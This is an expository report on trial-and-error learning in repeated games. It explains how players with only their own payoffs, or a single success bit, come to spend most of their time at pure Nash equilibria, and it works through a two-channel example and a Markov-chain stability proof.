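# Trial-and-error learning in repeated games: reaching Nash equilibrium with one-bit feedback

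## Repeated play when each player sees only its own result

Trial-and-error learning is a family of rules for playing an unknown game repeatedly. Each player keeps a usual action, occasionally tries another, and reacts only to its own payoffs. It does not observe the other players and need not know that they exist. The economist H. Peyton Young proposed the best-known rule, called interactive trial and error learning, in *Learning by Trial and Error* (2008); a journal version followed in 2009. If every player follows this rule, the group spends most of its time at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its own action alone. The proof covers nearly all games that have such an equilibrium without randomising. Engineers have since applied the rule to radio networks, where a transmitter may receive only one bit of outside information, indicating whether its last transmission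 succeeded.

Young starts with the example of commuters driving to work across a city. The routes they choose together determine the congestion each of them meets. No commuter can list the other drivers, let alone their routes, or write down how those routes affect the length of the trip. Each knows only which road they took and how long the trip lasted. Firms in a crowded market and traders on a financial exchange are in much the same position.

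A driver alone on the roads could try two routes, compare the times and keep the quicker one. Commuters cannot rely on this comparison, because the others are experimenting too. Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) point out in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* that a player may repeat an action and get a different result even when the payoffs have no random noise. When several players learn at once, each changes what the others are trying to learn, and Young treats this feedback loop as unavoidable in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*.

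### The game and its equilibria

The *stage game* is the game that the players face in a single period. It has a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning*, use the name "static game" for the same object. An *action profile* a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists one action for each player, and uᵢ(a) is the payoff that player i then receives. Let a₋ᵢ stand for the actions of everyone except i. A profile a* is a *pure Nash equilibrium* if, for every player i and every action aᵢ open to it,

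uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ).

"Pure" means that no player randomises. In a mixed equilibrium, players choose their actions at random, and no player can raise its average payoff by changing its own probabilities.

In repeated play, the same players face the same stage game every period. They choose their actions simultaneously, and each then receives its payoff. A learning rule uses what a player has observed so far to assign a probability to each of its actions in the next period. The relevant equilibria are those of the stage game.

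For the commuters, each morning is a period, a route is an action, and a shorter drive is a higher payoff. They are at a pure Nash equilibrium on any morning when no driver would have arrived sooner by switching roads while the others kept to theirs. This equilibrium may still be a poor outcome for the city. Pradelski and Young (2010) note in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* that simple learning rules can lead to quite inefficient equilibria in congestion games of this type.

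The running example is a much smaller game. Two players each choose channel 1 or channel 2. If they choose different channels, both succeed and get a payoff of 1. If they choose the same channel, both fail and get 0.

| | Player 2 on channel 1 | Player 2 on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 on channel 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 on channel 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two profiles in which the players use different channels are the pure Nash equilibria, because each player gets 1 and would get 0 by switching alone. When both are on the same channel, both get 0. Either would get 1 by switching alone, but if both switch at once they collide again. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses a channel by a fair coin toss every period and succeeds half the time.

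### What a player can see

How hard it is for the players to end up on different channels depends on what they observe. If they see one another's actions and payoffs, and their rules may depend on all of this information, the task is nearly trivial, because whoever writes the rules can simply have player 1 take channel 1 and player 2 take channel 2. Foster and Young (2006) set such rules aside for this reason in *Regret testing*.

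An *uncoupled* rule may use the player's own payoff function and the other players' actions, but no information about their payoffs. In the example, a player would know that sharing a channel gives a payoff of 0 and would see that its opponent was on channel 1 last period, so it could work out that channel 2 would have given 1. Fictitious play, an old rule in which each player responds optimally to the frequencies of its opponents' past actions, is uncoupled.

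A *completely uncoupled* rule uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs. Some authors write "radically uncoupled" or "payoff-based" for the same thing. Marden and colleagues express the difference through the inputs of the rule. Let pᵢ(t) be the probabilities with which player i chooses its actions in period t. With sight of the others' actions and knowledge of its own payoff function, a player can use

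pᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(a(0), …, a(t−1); uᵢ),

whereas a completely uncoupled player has only

pᵢ(t) = Fᵢ({aᵢ(0), uᵢ(a(0))}, …, {aᵢ(t−1), uᵢ(a(t−1))}).

The player no longer knows the payoff function or sees the other players' actions. It has only its own payoff from each past period and cannot calculate what a different action would have earned. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, compares the game to a black box that takes an action and returns a payoff. In the two-channel game, the player knows that it chose channel 1 and got 0, but not whether a rival or a broken aerial caused this.

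Shah and Marden (2026) use "completely uncoupled" in the same sense in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*. They apply the term to wind farms, where each turbine slows the air that reaches the turbines behind it and no engineer has an accurate model of the effect. They cite completely uncoupled rules that lead to Nash equilibria, and others that lead to the action profiles with the highest total payoff. Nearly all of these results assume that every player follows the same rule, as does the trial-and-error rule's guarantee.

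### One bit of feedback

*One-bit feedback* is a yes-or-no signal that tells a player whether its last action succeeded. Papers on radio networks use the phrase for two quite different situations.

In one of them the player adds something it already knows. Rose, Perlaza and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning*, study n transmitter-receiver pairs that share C channels. Each transmitter picks a channel and one of Q power levels, and succeeds if its signal is strong enough relative to noise and interference. The receiver sends back one bit. But the transmitter knows its own power p, so it can compute a payoff

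u = [(P − p)/P + βs] / (1 + β),

where P is the highest power available, s is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and β sets how much success counts against saving power. Take β = 3. A success at half power is then worth (0.5 + 3)/4 = 0.875, a failure at half power 0.125, and staying silent 0.25. The single bit has become a graded payoff, with up to two values for each power level, and the player can tell a cheap success from an expensive one.

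In the other situation, the player observes only the bit. Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues (2011), in *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks*, consider radio devices that observe whether they met their own requirement, such as a minimum data rate, but not by how much they passed or missed it. Each player tries only to meet its requirement, not to maximise anything, and the target is a *satisfaction equilibrium*, an action profile at which every player succeeds. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, every satisfaction equilibrium is also a pure Nash equilibrium, but a pure Nash equilibrium need not be a satisfaction equilibrium. Perlaza and colleagues give a game with two players and two actions each in which one Nash equilibrium satisfies both players, but at the other, player 2 gets 0 whichever action it takes, as long as player 1 does not change its own. In the two-channel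 game, however, both pure Nash equilibria satisfy both players.

The original trial-and-error rule uses numerical payoffs. Each player stores a *benchmark action*, its usual one, and a *benchmark payoff*, the payoff it expects from that action, and compares each new payoff with the benchmark. Where payoffs take only two values, as in the two-channel game, the bit is the payoff and the rule applies unchanged. Where actions have known costs, the player must first construct a numerical payoff from the bit and the cost, as the transmitters of Rose and colleagues do. One-bit learning is thus either a special case of the original setting or an adaptation of it, and theorems about numerical payoffs carry over only if their conditions still hold. The most likely problem is ties, which are common in games with only two payoff values. For games with three or more players, though not for two-player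 games, Young's theorem requires enough variation in payoffs for the players to affect one another.

### Three senses of "converge"

Authors in this field use "converge" for at least three different things.

Play may settle permanently, with the players repeating the same equilibrium from some period on. This can happen under the rule that Perlaza and colleagues study for players who receive only one bit of feedback, in which a player repeats its action after a success and draws a new one at random after a failure. If two players collide in the two-channel game and each picks its next channel with a fair coin, they have an even chance of separating at each attempt, and once they separate, neither moves again.

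Babichenko (2010) uses a looser criterion, which requires that, with probability one, the share of periods spent at some pure Nash equilibrium tends to one. Players may keep leaving equilibrium forever, provided that their departures become increasingly rare.

Young sets a still weaker requirement. Let pₜ be the proportion of the first t periods in which the players are at a pure Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium play occurs "at least r of the time" if, with probability one, the lower limit of pₜ as t grows is at least r. The theorem for the trial-and-error rule guarantees this for actual play, for any share r below one, if the *experimentation rate* ε is low enough. This rate is the probability that a content player, one with no current reason to search, tries another action in a given period.

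A fixed ε rules out anything stronger in the two-channel game. If both players are content on different channels and ε = 0.01, they will be on different channels next period with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, where the second term is the chance that both experiment and swap places. Collisions therefore continue at a steady rate, however long play lasts. The benchmark actions stay at equilibrium through an isolated experiment, so counting them gives a higher frequency of equilibrium than counting the actions actually played. Rose and colleagues note that the theorem uses a different notion of convergence from the usual one, and Pradelski and Young state that their own variant of the rule does not converge to equilibrium, even with high probability.

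All three criteria concern what the players do together in each period, not just long-run averages. If two players both use channel 1 in odd periods and channel 2 in even ones, each divides its time equally between the channels, as in the mixed equilibrium, but neither ever succeeds. Foster and Young do not accept cumulative frequencies as a substitute for period-by-period behaviour.

### From regret testing to the trial-and-error rule

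Until the mid-2000s, nobody knew whether a rule without any model of the opponents could bring period-by-period play to Nash equilibrium outside special classes of games. Foster and Young gave a completely uncoupled rule, *regret testing*, that does so for every finite two-player game.

A player has a set of mixed strategies, each of which assigns fixed probabilities to the actions, such as 0.6 to channel 1 and 0.4 to channel 2. It keeps one strategy for a day, which consists of many periods. In each period it draws its action from that strategy, except that at random times it experiments by choosing among all actions with equal probability. At the end of the day it computes its average payoff from the non-experimental periods and, for each action separately, its average payoff from the experimental periods. If some action's experimental average exceeds the non-experimental average by more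 than a tolerance τ, the player picks a new strategy at random from the set, with every strategy having some chance of being chosen. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

In the two-channel game, suppose both hats contain only tickets for channel 1 and each player is on the phone in a tenth of all periods. Each player's opponent then strays to channel 2 in 5% of periods, so the player's average payoff is about 0.05 from channel 1 off the phone and about 0.95 from channel 2 during calls. The gap of 0.9 exceeds any modest tolerance, so both players change hats. If one hat contains only channel 1 tickets and the other only channel 2 tickets, the averages are reversed and both players keep their hats. If each hat is half channel 1 and half channel 2, both channels give an average payoff of about 0.5 and neither player sees a reason to change. Regret testing can therefore also settle at the mixed equilibrium,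 where each player fails half the time.

Foster and Young prove that, for any small margin η, the rule can be set (with long enough days, fine enough hats, rare enough calls and a small enough tolerance) so that at every sufficiently late date, with probability at least 1 − η, neither player could gain more than η by changing strategy. The players search for new hats blindly and do not recognise an equilibrium when they find one. The result holds because the expected time to reach a near-equilibrium is much shorter than the expected time to leave it.

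Germano and Lugosi modified regret testing so that the players' probabilities converge with probability one, with any finite number of players. According to Talebi's summary, the version that relies on payoffs alone reaches an exact equilibrium in games without special coincidences among payoffs, and an approximate one otherwise. Convergence is slow, however, and Talebi reports that the number of rounds a closely related variant needs grows exponentially with the total number of actions in the game.

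The *simple experimentation* rule of Marden and colleagues uses no statistics. A player repeats its benchmark action except for an occasional random try. If the try yields more than the benchmark payoff, the player adopts the new action and payoff as its benchmarks; if not, it returns to the old action. When it has not experimented, it records its latest payoff as the new benchmark. When two players are stuck on the same channel, only one has to try the other channel while its opponent stays. The mover's payoff then rises from 0 to 1, so it keeps the new channel, and the opponent also records a 1.

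The guarantee covers *weakly acyclic* games, in which some sequence of moves leads from any action profile to a pure Nash equilibrium, with one player moving at a time and each move raising that player's own payoff. For any probability below one, if players experiment rarely enough, they are at equilibrium with at least that probability in every sufficiently late period. Outside this class, improving moves may cycle without ever reaching an equilibrium, and a player that accepts only improvements cannot leave the cycle.

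Young traces the difficulty to a kind of error that a lone experimenter in a stable world does not face. A player can go wrong by trying a worse action, but also by keeping an action that someone else's move has made worse. Under simple experimentation, a player responds to the second event only by lowering its expectations. Under the trial-and-error rule, a player whose usual action starts to give a lower payoff waits one period and, if the loss persists, begins to search at random among all its actions. Four moods (content, watchful, hopeful and discontent) record the player's stage in this process. The random search breaks the cycles and extends the guarantee from weakly acyclic games to almost all games that have a pure Nash equilibrium.

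## How the trial-and-error rule works

A player that follows the trial-and-error rule carries three things from one period to the next: its mood, its benchmark action and its benchmark payoff. Young writes them as a triple,

zᵢ = (mᵢ, āᵢ, ūᵢ),

which is the player's *state*. It is also the player's entire memory. In the two-channel game, with four moods, two actions and two payoffs, a player has 16 possible states and a pair of players has 256.

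### The transitions

A player's mood determines how it chooses its action. A content player repeats its benchmark action with probability 1 − ε and experiments with probability ε, choosing each of its other actions with equal probability. Watchful and hopeful players always repeat their benchmark action. A discontent player chooses at random from all its actions, including the benchmark action.

After receiving its payoff, the player compares it with the benchmark payoff and updates its state.

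| Mood | Action just played | Payoff against benchmark | Next mood | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Experiment | Higher | Content | New action, new payoff |
| Content | Experiment | Equal or lower | Content | No change |
| Content | Benchmark action | Higher | Hopeful | No change |
| Content | Benchmark action | Equal | Content | No change |
| Content | Benchmark action | Lower | Watchful | No change |
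| Watchful | Benchmark action | Higher | Hopeful | No change |
| Watchful | Benchmark action | Equal | Content | No change |
| Watchful | Benchmark action | Lower | Discontent | No change |
| Hopeful | Benchmark action | Higher | Content | Same action, new payoff |
| Hopeful | Benchmark action | Equal | Content | No change |
| Hopeful | Benchmark action | Lower | Watchful | No change |
| Discontent | Random action | Any | Content, with probability φ | New action, new payoff |
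| Discontent | Random action | Any | Discontent, with probability 1 − φ | No change |

The last two rows contain the only random step in the update. The *response function* φ(uᵢ, ūᵢ) gives the probability that a discontent player stops searching and accepts the action it has just tried and the payoff it has just received. Young finds it natural for φ to rise with the new payoff and fall with the old benchmark, but his theorem requires only that φ stay at least some fixed distance from both 0 and 1. A discontent player may therefore settle for a poor action, or keep searching after it has recovered its old payoff. In Pradelski and Young's later version, the probability of accepting an action depends on its payoff in a specific way that favours some equilibria over others.

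### Active and passive errors

In Young's terms, a player makes an *active error* by trying an action that does not raise their payoff, and a *passive error* by keeping an action that someone else's move has made worse.

After an active error, the player knows that it experimented, so it goes back to its benchmark action and loses at most one period's payoff. After a passive error, the player does not know whether the loss will last. If another player experimented once and will go back next period, the best response is to do nothing. If the other player has moved for good, the old action may no longer yield the benchmark payoff. Pradelski and Young give the example of a commuter who occasionally tries a new road out of curiosity, but starts actively looking for one only when the usual road has been slow for several days.

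The watchful mood gives the player time to distinguish the two cases. If a player became discontent as soon as its payoff dropped, one player's experiment at an equilibrium could start a random search by another, and equilibria would break down about as often as players experiment. With the waiting period, the experimenter has normally returned to its benchmark action by the time the watchful player checks its payoff again, so the watchful player becomes content with its old benchmarks.

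Similarly, a hopeful player raises its benchmark payoff only if a higher payoff lasts for a second period. Suppose instead that a player at equilibrium raised its benchmark as soon as someone else's experiment increased its payoff. In the next period, its payoff would return to normal, which would now be below the benchmark. After one more normal period, the player would become discontent, even though the players were back at equilibrium.

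Young chose a wait of one period for convenience and notes that any fixed number of periods would do.

### The two-channel game with ε = 0.02

Suppose that both players are content, with channel 1 as their benchmark action and 0 as their benchmark payoff. They collide every period, but each gets the payoff of 0 that it expects. Neither can become watchful, because no payoff is lower than 0. In this rule, "content" means that a player is getting the payoff it is used to, even if that payoff is very low.

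Only an experiment can end the collisions, and only if one player experiments alone. If both switch in the same period, they meet on channel 2, get 0 again and go back. The probability of a lone experiment is

2ε(1 − ε) = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392

per period, so the expected wait is 1/0.0392, or about 25.5 periods.

If player 1 tries channel 2, it receives 1, which beats its benchmark of 0, so it adopts channel 2 and a payoff of 1 as its new benchmarks. Player 2, still on channel 1, also receives 1. Because its payoff rose without it changing channel, it becomes hopeful. In the next period both players normally succeed again, and player 2 becomes content with a benchmark payoff of 1. There is a 2% chance that player 1 experiments again in that period and prevents this. Player 2 then goes back to expecting 0 and becomes hopeful again at the next success.

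The players are now at a pure Nash equilibrium, and the chance that exactly one of them experiments in a given period is still 0.0392. This time, if player 1 tries player 2's channel, both get 0. Player 1 keeps its old benchmarks, while player 2 becomes watchful and stays where it is. With probability 0.98, player 1 returns to its own channel in the next period, both succeed, and player 2 is content again, so each player has lost one success.

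With probability 0.02, however, player 1 experiments a second time. Player 2 now gets less than its benchmark for the second period running and becomes discontent. Pradelski and Young trace the same sequence in a two-player coordination game. The probability that it begins in any given period of settled play is

2ε(1 − ε) × ε = 0.000784,

or about 2ε² = 0.0008. The second factor is simply ε because player 2, being watchful, cannot experiment. On average, about 1,300 periods pass before one of the players becomes discontent, roughly fifty times the wait for a collision to end. A lower ε lengthens both times but widens the gap: at ε = 0.002 they are about 250 and 126,000 periods. This difference between one experiment and two is the basis of Young's general theorem.

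In one possible breakdown, player 1 starts with channel 1 as its benchmark action, player 2 starts with channel 2, and both have a benchmark payoff of 1.

| Period | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Payoffs | Player 1 becomes | Player 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (experiment) | 2 | 0, 0 | Content | Watchful |
| 2 | 2 (experiment) | 2 | 0, 0 | Content | Discontent |
| 3 | 1 | 1 (random) | 0, 0 | Watchful | Discontent |
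| 4 | 1 | 1 (random) | 0, 0 | Discontent | Discontent |
| 5 | 2 (random) | 2 (random) | 0, 0 | Discontent | Discontent |
| 6 | 2 (random) | 1 (random) | 1, 1 | Content | Discontent |
| 7 | 2 | 1 (random) | 1, 1 | Content | Content |

In periods 3 and 4, player 2's search lands on player 1's channel twice in a row, and player 1 becomes discontent as well. Pradelski and Young describe this spread of discontent as contagion. In period 6 the players choose different channels by chance. Player 1 accepts the result, but player 2 keeps searching until period 7, when it happens to draw channel 1 again and accepts it. The players are now at the other equilibrium, with their channels swapped. If player 2 had drawn channel 2 in period 3 and accepted it, the players would have returned to the old equilibrium immediately.

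How a breakdown ends depends on the response function φ. Talebi ran the rule with several response functions, including 0.6u − 0.1ū + 0.05, with values clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99. In the two-channel game, a discontent player always has a benchmark payoff of 1, because a payoff cannot fall below a benchmark of 0. With this function, the player accepts a success with probability 0.55 and a failure with probability 0.01. If there are no further experiments, the search lasts about four periods on average after player 2 becomes discontent.

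Another of Talebi's functions, 0.001u − 0.05ū + 0.95, gives an acceptance probability of about 0.9 after either result, so a discontent player tends to keep the first channel it draws. About a quarter of breakdowns end with both players content on the same channel, and it then takes another 25.5 periods on average before one of them experiments alone. With the first function, fewer than one breakdown in a thousand ends this way. Both functions satisfy Young's condition on φ, so his theorem covers them, but they can perform quite differently at a given ε.

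### What discontent is for

In the two-channel game, the players would do better without the discontent mood. Under the simple experimentation rule of Marden and colleagues, a player whose payoff drops through no action of its own keeps its action and lowers its benchmark payoff. If player 1 experiments twice in a row, player 2 lowers its benchmark payoff to 0 for a while and then raises it back to 1, without starting a search. The benchmark actions leave equilibrium only if one player experiments alone and both experiment in the next period. If an experiment always means switching channels, this has a probability of about 2ε³ per period, or 0.000016 at ε = 0.02, compared with 0.0008 for the trial-and-error rule. Simple experimentation repairs a collision as quickly as the trial-and-error rule does.

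Experimenting at equilibrium is wasteful in this game because no payoff is higher than 1. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, propose a variant in which a player that receives the highest possible payoff stops experimenting.

Discontent is useful in games that are not weakly acyclic. In these games, some action profiles have no *better-reply path* (a series of improving moves by one player at a time) to a pure Nash equilibrium. The two-channel game is a potential game, which is a special type of weakly acyclic game. Each improving move in a potential game raises a single function of the action profile by exactly as much as it raises the mover's payoff, so a better-reply path can never return to its starting point. In the two-channel game, this function is 1 when the players choose different channels and 0 when they choose the same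 one.

Weakly acyclic games may contain cycles, provided that there is a way out. Marden and colleagues give this example, in which player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the players start at Middle–Left and each mover always picks its best reply, they cycle endlessly through Middle–Centre, Down–Centre, Down–Left and back to Middle–Left. But at Middle–Centre, player 1 could also gain 0.1 by moving to Up. Player 2 would then gain by moving to Right, which would bring them to the equilibrium. Under simple experimentation, player 1 adopts any improvement it tries, so it eventually makes this less profitable move. For this reason, the proof for simple experimentation requires weak acyclicity, which means that from any settled profile outside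 equilibrium, some chain of successful experiments, each by one player alone, leads to an equilibrium.

Remove the exit and the rule fails. A set of lecture slides by Young, in *Strategic Learning*, contains the following game, to which the row and column names are an addition:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

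The only pure Nash equilibrium is Bottom–Right. In each of the four upper-left cells, one player can gain by switching actions, and every improving switch leads to another of those cells. Under simple experimentation, players who start there never settle at the equilibrium. Player 1 can get at most 1 from Bottom, and its benchmark payoff never falls below 1 while its benchmark action is Top or Middle, so it never adopts Bottom. Player 2 never adopts Right for the same reason.

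Under the trial-and-error rule, play can leave Top–Left after one experiment, but it takes two to leave Bottom–Right. Suppose both players are content at Top–Left, with benchmark payoffs of 3 and 2. Player 2 experiments with Centre, receives 3 and adopts it. Player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 2, and it becomes watchful. If nobody experiments in the next period, player 1 gets 2 again, becomes discontent and starts drawing rows at random. If it draws Bottom twice in a row without accepting it, player 2 receives 1 in both periods, well below its benchmark of 3, and also becomes discontent. With both players searching, they have a one-in-nine chance per period of drawing Bottom and Right together, and some chance that both then accept. None of the steps after the first experiment becomes less likely as ε shrinks.

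Moving to the equilibrium leaves both players worse off, since each receives 1 there and received 2 or 3 in the cycle. Random search leads them to a profile where neither can gain by being the only one to change action, whether or not they were better off before.

### How often simple experimentation would be enough

Weakly acyclic games appear to be common, although Young remarks that they "have a fairly special structure". In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) consider all games of a given size in which no player is indifferent between two of its own actions, whatever the others do. They rank payoffs only by order, so the number of games is finite, and study what share of those with a pure Nash equilibrium are weakly acyclic. When there are many more players than actions per player, nearly all of them are, and the share of exceptions shrinks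 exponentially as the number of players grows. Games without any best-reply cycle are extremely rare, so a typical large game has such cycles but also has ways out of them.

Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, study games with many actions and few players. They examine a stronger property than weak acyclicity, which requires that best replies can lead from every profile outside equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. As the number of actions grows, the share of games that lack this property tends to 100% for two players, about 1.3% for three and 0.002% for four. Nearly all two-player games also fail to be weakly acyclic if players may make only best replies, but nearly all those with a pure equilibrium are weakly acyclic if any improving move is allowed. This last result applies to simple experimentation, which accepts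 any improvement. Johnston and colleagues conclude that rules of this kind lead to equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of the games that have a pure equilibrium and no indifference.

The discontent mood would seldom be necessary for a game picked at random from this collection. But these counts give every ordering of payoffs equal weight, and games that arise from roads, markets or radio channels are not random draws. The counts also exclude ties, which one-bit payoffs make unavoidable in any game where a player has more than two actions. A designer who knows that the game is a potential game can use simple experimentation and avoid the breakdowns that discontent causes. If the designer knows nothing about the game, the trial-and-error rule may be preferable because it can also escape cycles that players cannot leave through improving moves.

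## Proof that play is at equilibrium most of the time

In the two-channel game, one experiment can end a collision, but it takes two to upset an equilibrium. Young proves that nearly every finite game with a pure Nash equilibrium has a similar imbalance, and that this imbalance keeps play at equilibrium most of the time.

### The two theorems

Young's first theorem is about *interdependent* games. In an interdependent game, from any action profile, any group short of all players can change the payoff of someone outside it. Formally, for every profile a and every non-empty group S that leaves somebody out, there is a player i outside S and a joint choice of actions a′ₛ for the group such that

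uᵢ(a′ₛ, a₋ₛ) ≠ uᵢ(a),

where a₋ₛ stands for the unchanged actions of everyone else. Any game without payoff ties meets this condition, and so do many games with ties. Pradelski and Young give the example of city traffic. A driver who moves from one quiet road to another makes no difference to most other drivers, but can always turn onto a road that somebody else is using and slow that person down.

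*Theorem 1.* Suppose an interdependent game has at least one pure Nash equilibrium and every player follows the trial-and-error rule. Then, for any δ > 0, if the experimentation rate ε is low enough, the players are at a pure Nash equilibrium at least a fraction 1 − δ of the time.

*Theorem 2.* With two players, the same holds for every finite game that has a pure Nash equilibrium, interdependent or not.

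Young writes ε where this report uses δ, and states that players are at equilibrium "at least 1 − ε of the time". Talebi gives the same figure when restating the theorem from the 2009 journal version. In the abstract of that version, Young gives no figure and writes only that the rule "implements Nash equilibrium behavior".

Taken literally, the claim that play is at equilibrium 1 − ε of the time is too strong. Suppose both players in the two-channel game are content on different channels and ε = 0.02. The chance that exactly one of them experiments and causes a collision is 0.0392. In the next period the other player is watchful and cannot experiment, so these lone experiments take up 0.0392/1.0392, or about 3.8%, of all periods. Play is therefore at equilibrium at most 96.2% of the time, which is less than the claimed 98%. Lowering ε does not help, because lone experiments still take up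 about 2ε of the time and the claim allows only ε. With n players, the share of time lost can approach nε.

The proof does not need the stronger wording because it rests on stochastic stability, which Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, defines in terms of any share p below one. Pradelski and Young likewise use a separate small number, δ, for the shortfall from one. δ must be fixed first, and ε then chosen small enough for it. In the two-channel game, a δ of 0.01 requires an ε below 0.005.

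### Markov chains, resistance and trees

A *Markov chain* moves among a fixed list of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The trial-and-error rule produces a Markov chain because the players' current moods, benchmark actions and benchmark payoffs determine the probabilities of their next ones. In the two-channel game the chain has 256 states. If a chain can get from every state to every other, the long-run share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on where it starts. These shares are its *stationary distribution*.

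A *perturbed* Markov chain is a family of chains, one for each value of a small parameter, here the experimentation rate ε. When ε is small, each possible transition has a probability of about c × εʳ, where c and r do not depend on ε. The exponent r is the *resistance* of the transition. A transition that needs no experiment has zero resistance, and each experiment by a content player adds one. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities, so its resistance is the sum of their resistances.

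A three-state chain with made-up numbers, loosely modelled on the two-channel game, shows how resistances determine the long-run share of time spent in each state. In "collision", the players are content on the same channel. In "equilibrium", they are content on different channels. In "search", at least one of them is discontent. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current one.

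| From | To collision | To equilibrium | To search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 − ε | ε | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 1 − ε² | ε² |
| Search | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Any state can be the *root* of a tree. The tree gives every other state exactly one outgoing arrow, and following the arrows from any state leads to the root. The weight of a tree is the product of the probabilities on its arrows. By the Markov chain tree theorem, the long-run share of time the chain spends in a state is proportional to the total weight of all the trees rooted at that state. This chain has four trees.

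| Root | Arrows | Product | Total resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Collision → equilibrium, search → equilibrium | ε/2 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | Search → collision, collision → equilibrium | ε/4 | 1 |
| Collision | Equilibrium → search, search → collision | ε²/4 | 2 |
| Search | Collision → equilibrium, equilibrium → search | ε³ | 3 |

At ε = 0.02, the sums are 0.015 for equilibrium, 0.0001 for collision and 0.000008 for search. Dividing each by their total gives long-run shares of 99.29%, 0.66% and 0.05%. Waiting times give the same shares. An equilibrium lasts 2,500 periods on average, and the search that follows lasts 1.3. A third of searches end in a collision, which lasts 50 periods. At ε = 0.002, the equilibrium share rises to 99.93%.

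The *stochastic potential* of a state is the lowest total resistance of any tree rooted at it. In the example, the potentials are 1 for equilibrium, 2 for collision and 3 for search. As ε shrinks, products with higher powers of ε become negligible beside those with lower powers, so only the states with the lowest potential, called *stochastically stable* states, keep a non-negligible share of the time. Young (1993) proved the general theorem on perturbed Markov chains that this method relies on in *The Evolution of Conventions*, and used it to find which convention a population will follow most of the time.

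The tree with the least total resistance is not always the obvious one. In Young's 1996 paper, men and women settle on one of three norms for property in marriage: the man owns it, the woman owns it, or they own it jointly. A sole owner gets 5 and a spouse without property gets 1, while joint owners get 3 each. Resistance here is the share of one sex that has to depart from the norm before the other sex gains by following. It is 1/6 for a switch from one kind of sole ownership to the other, 1/4 for a switch from sole to joint ownership, and 3/8 for a switch from joint to sole.

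There are nine trees. If both kinds of sole ownership lead directly to joint ownership, the total is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Going from one kind of sole ownership to the other, and from there to joint ownership, gives a smaller total of 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. The smallest total for a tree rooted at either kind of sole ownership is 1/6 + 3/8 = 13/24, which is more than 5/12, so joint ownership is the stochastically stable norm.

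Listing every tree is infeasible for larger chains. If all transitions among 256 states were possible, each root would have 256²⁵⁴ trees. Taupin and colleagues describe a standard shortcut: group together any states that lead to each other at zero resistance, because such states have the same potential. Young's proof avoids listing trees by converting the lowest-resistance tree rooted at any non-equilibrium state into a tree with lower total resistance rooted at an equilibrium state.

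### Entering and leaving equilibrium

A state is *settled* if every player is content and each player's benchmark payoff equals the payoff from the benchmark actions. A settled state is an *equilibrium state* if its benchmark actions form a pure Nash equilibrium. Only four of the 256 states in the two-channel game are settled, one for each action profile, and two of those are equilibrium states.

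Any unsettled state can reach a settled one in at most three periods, at zero resistance. This happens if everyone plays their benchmark action in each of those periods and each discontent player then accepts the result. Watchful and hopeful players always play their benchmark action, content players do so with probability 1 − ε, and a discontent player with k actions does so with probability 1/k. The resistance is zero because none of these steps becomes less likely as ε shrinks. Suppose, for example, that both players have channel 1 as their benchmark action, and player 2 is content but still expects a payoff of 1. Player 2 becomes watchful after one collision and discontent after another, and in the third period it may draw channel 1 and accept the payoff of 0.

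Leaving a settled state takes at least one experiment, because content players who get what they expect do not otherwise change anything. Leaving an equilibrium state for one with different benchmark actions takes at least two. A lone experimenter cannot gain at a Nash equilibrium, and the watchful and hopeful moods keep everyone else from reacting to a single experiment. The benchmarks can change only if two players experiment at once or if another experiment follows before everyone is content again.

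This count depends on the one-period wait. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) includes a model without this wait. Two players each have two options and want to match. Each makes its best reply to the other's last move, except that with probability ε it picks an option at random. One error is enough to upset a match, and also to end a mismatch, in which the players would otherwise keep swapping options and missing each other. Every column of the model's transition matrix adds up to one, as every row does, so each of the four combinations of moves occurs a quarter of the time, however small ε is, and the players mismatch in half of all periods.

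The proof must still show that equilibrium is easier to reach than to leave. Young calls a transition *easy* if its resistance is 0 or 1 and no other transition out of the same state has a lower resistance. The claim is that a path of easy transitions leads from every non-equilibrium state to an equilibrium state.

The path first leads the players to a settled state, if they are not already in one. If the benchmark actions in that state are not an equilibrium, some player can gain by changing its action. Suppose that player experiments with the better action while the others keep theirs. This transition has a resistance of one, the lowest possible for leaving a settled state. The player then adopts the new action and expects a higher payoff than before.

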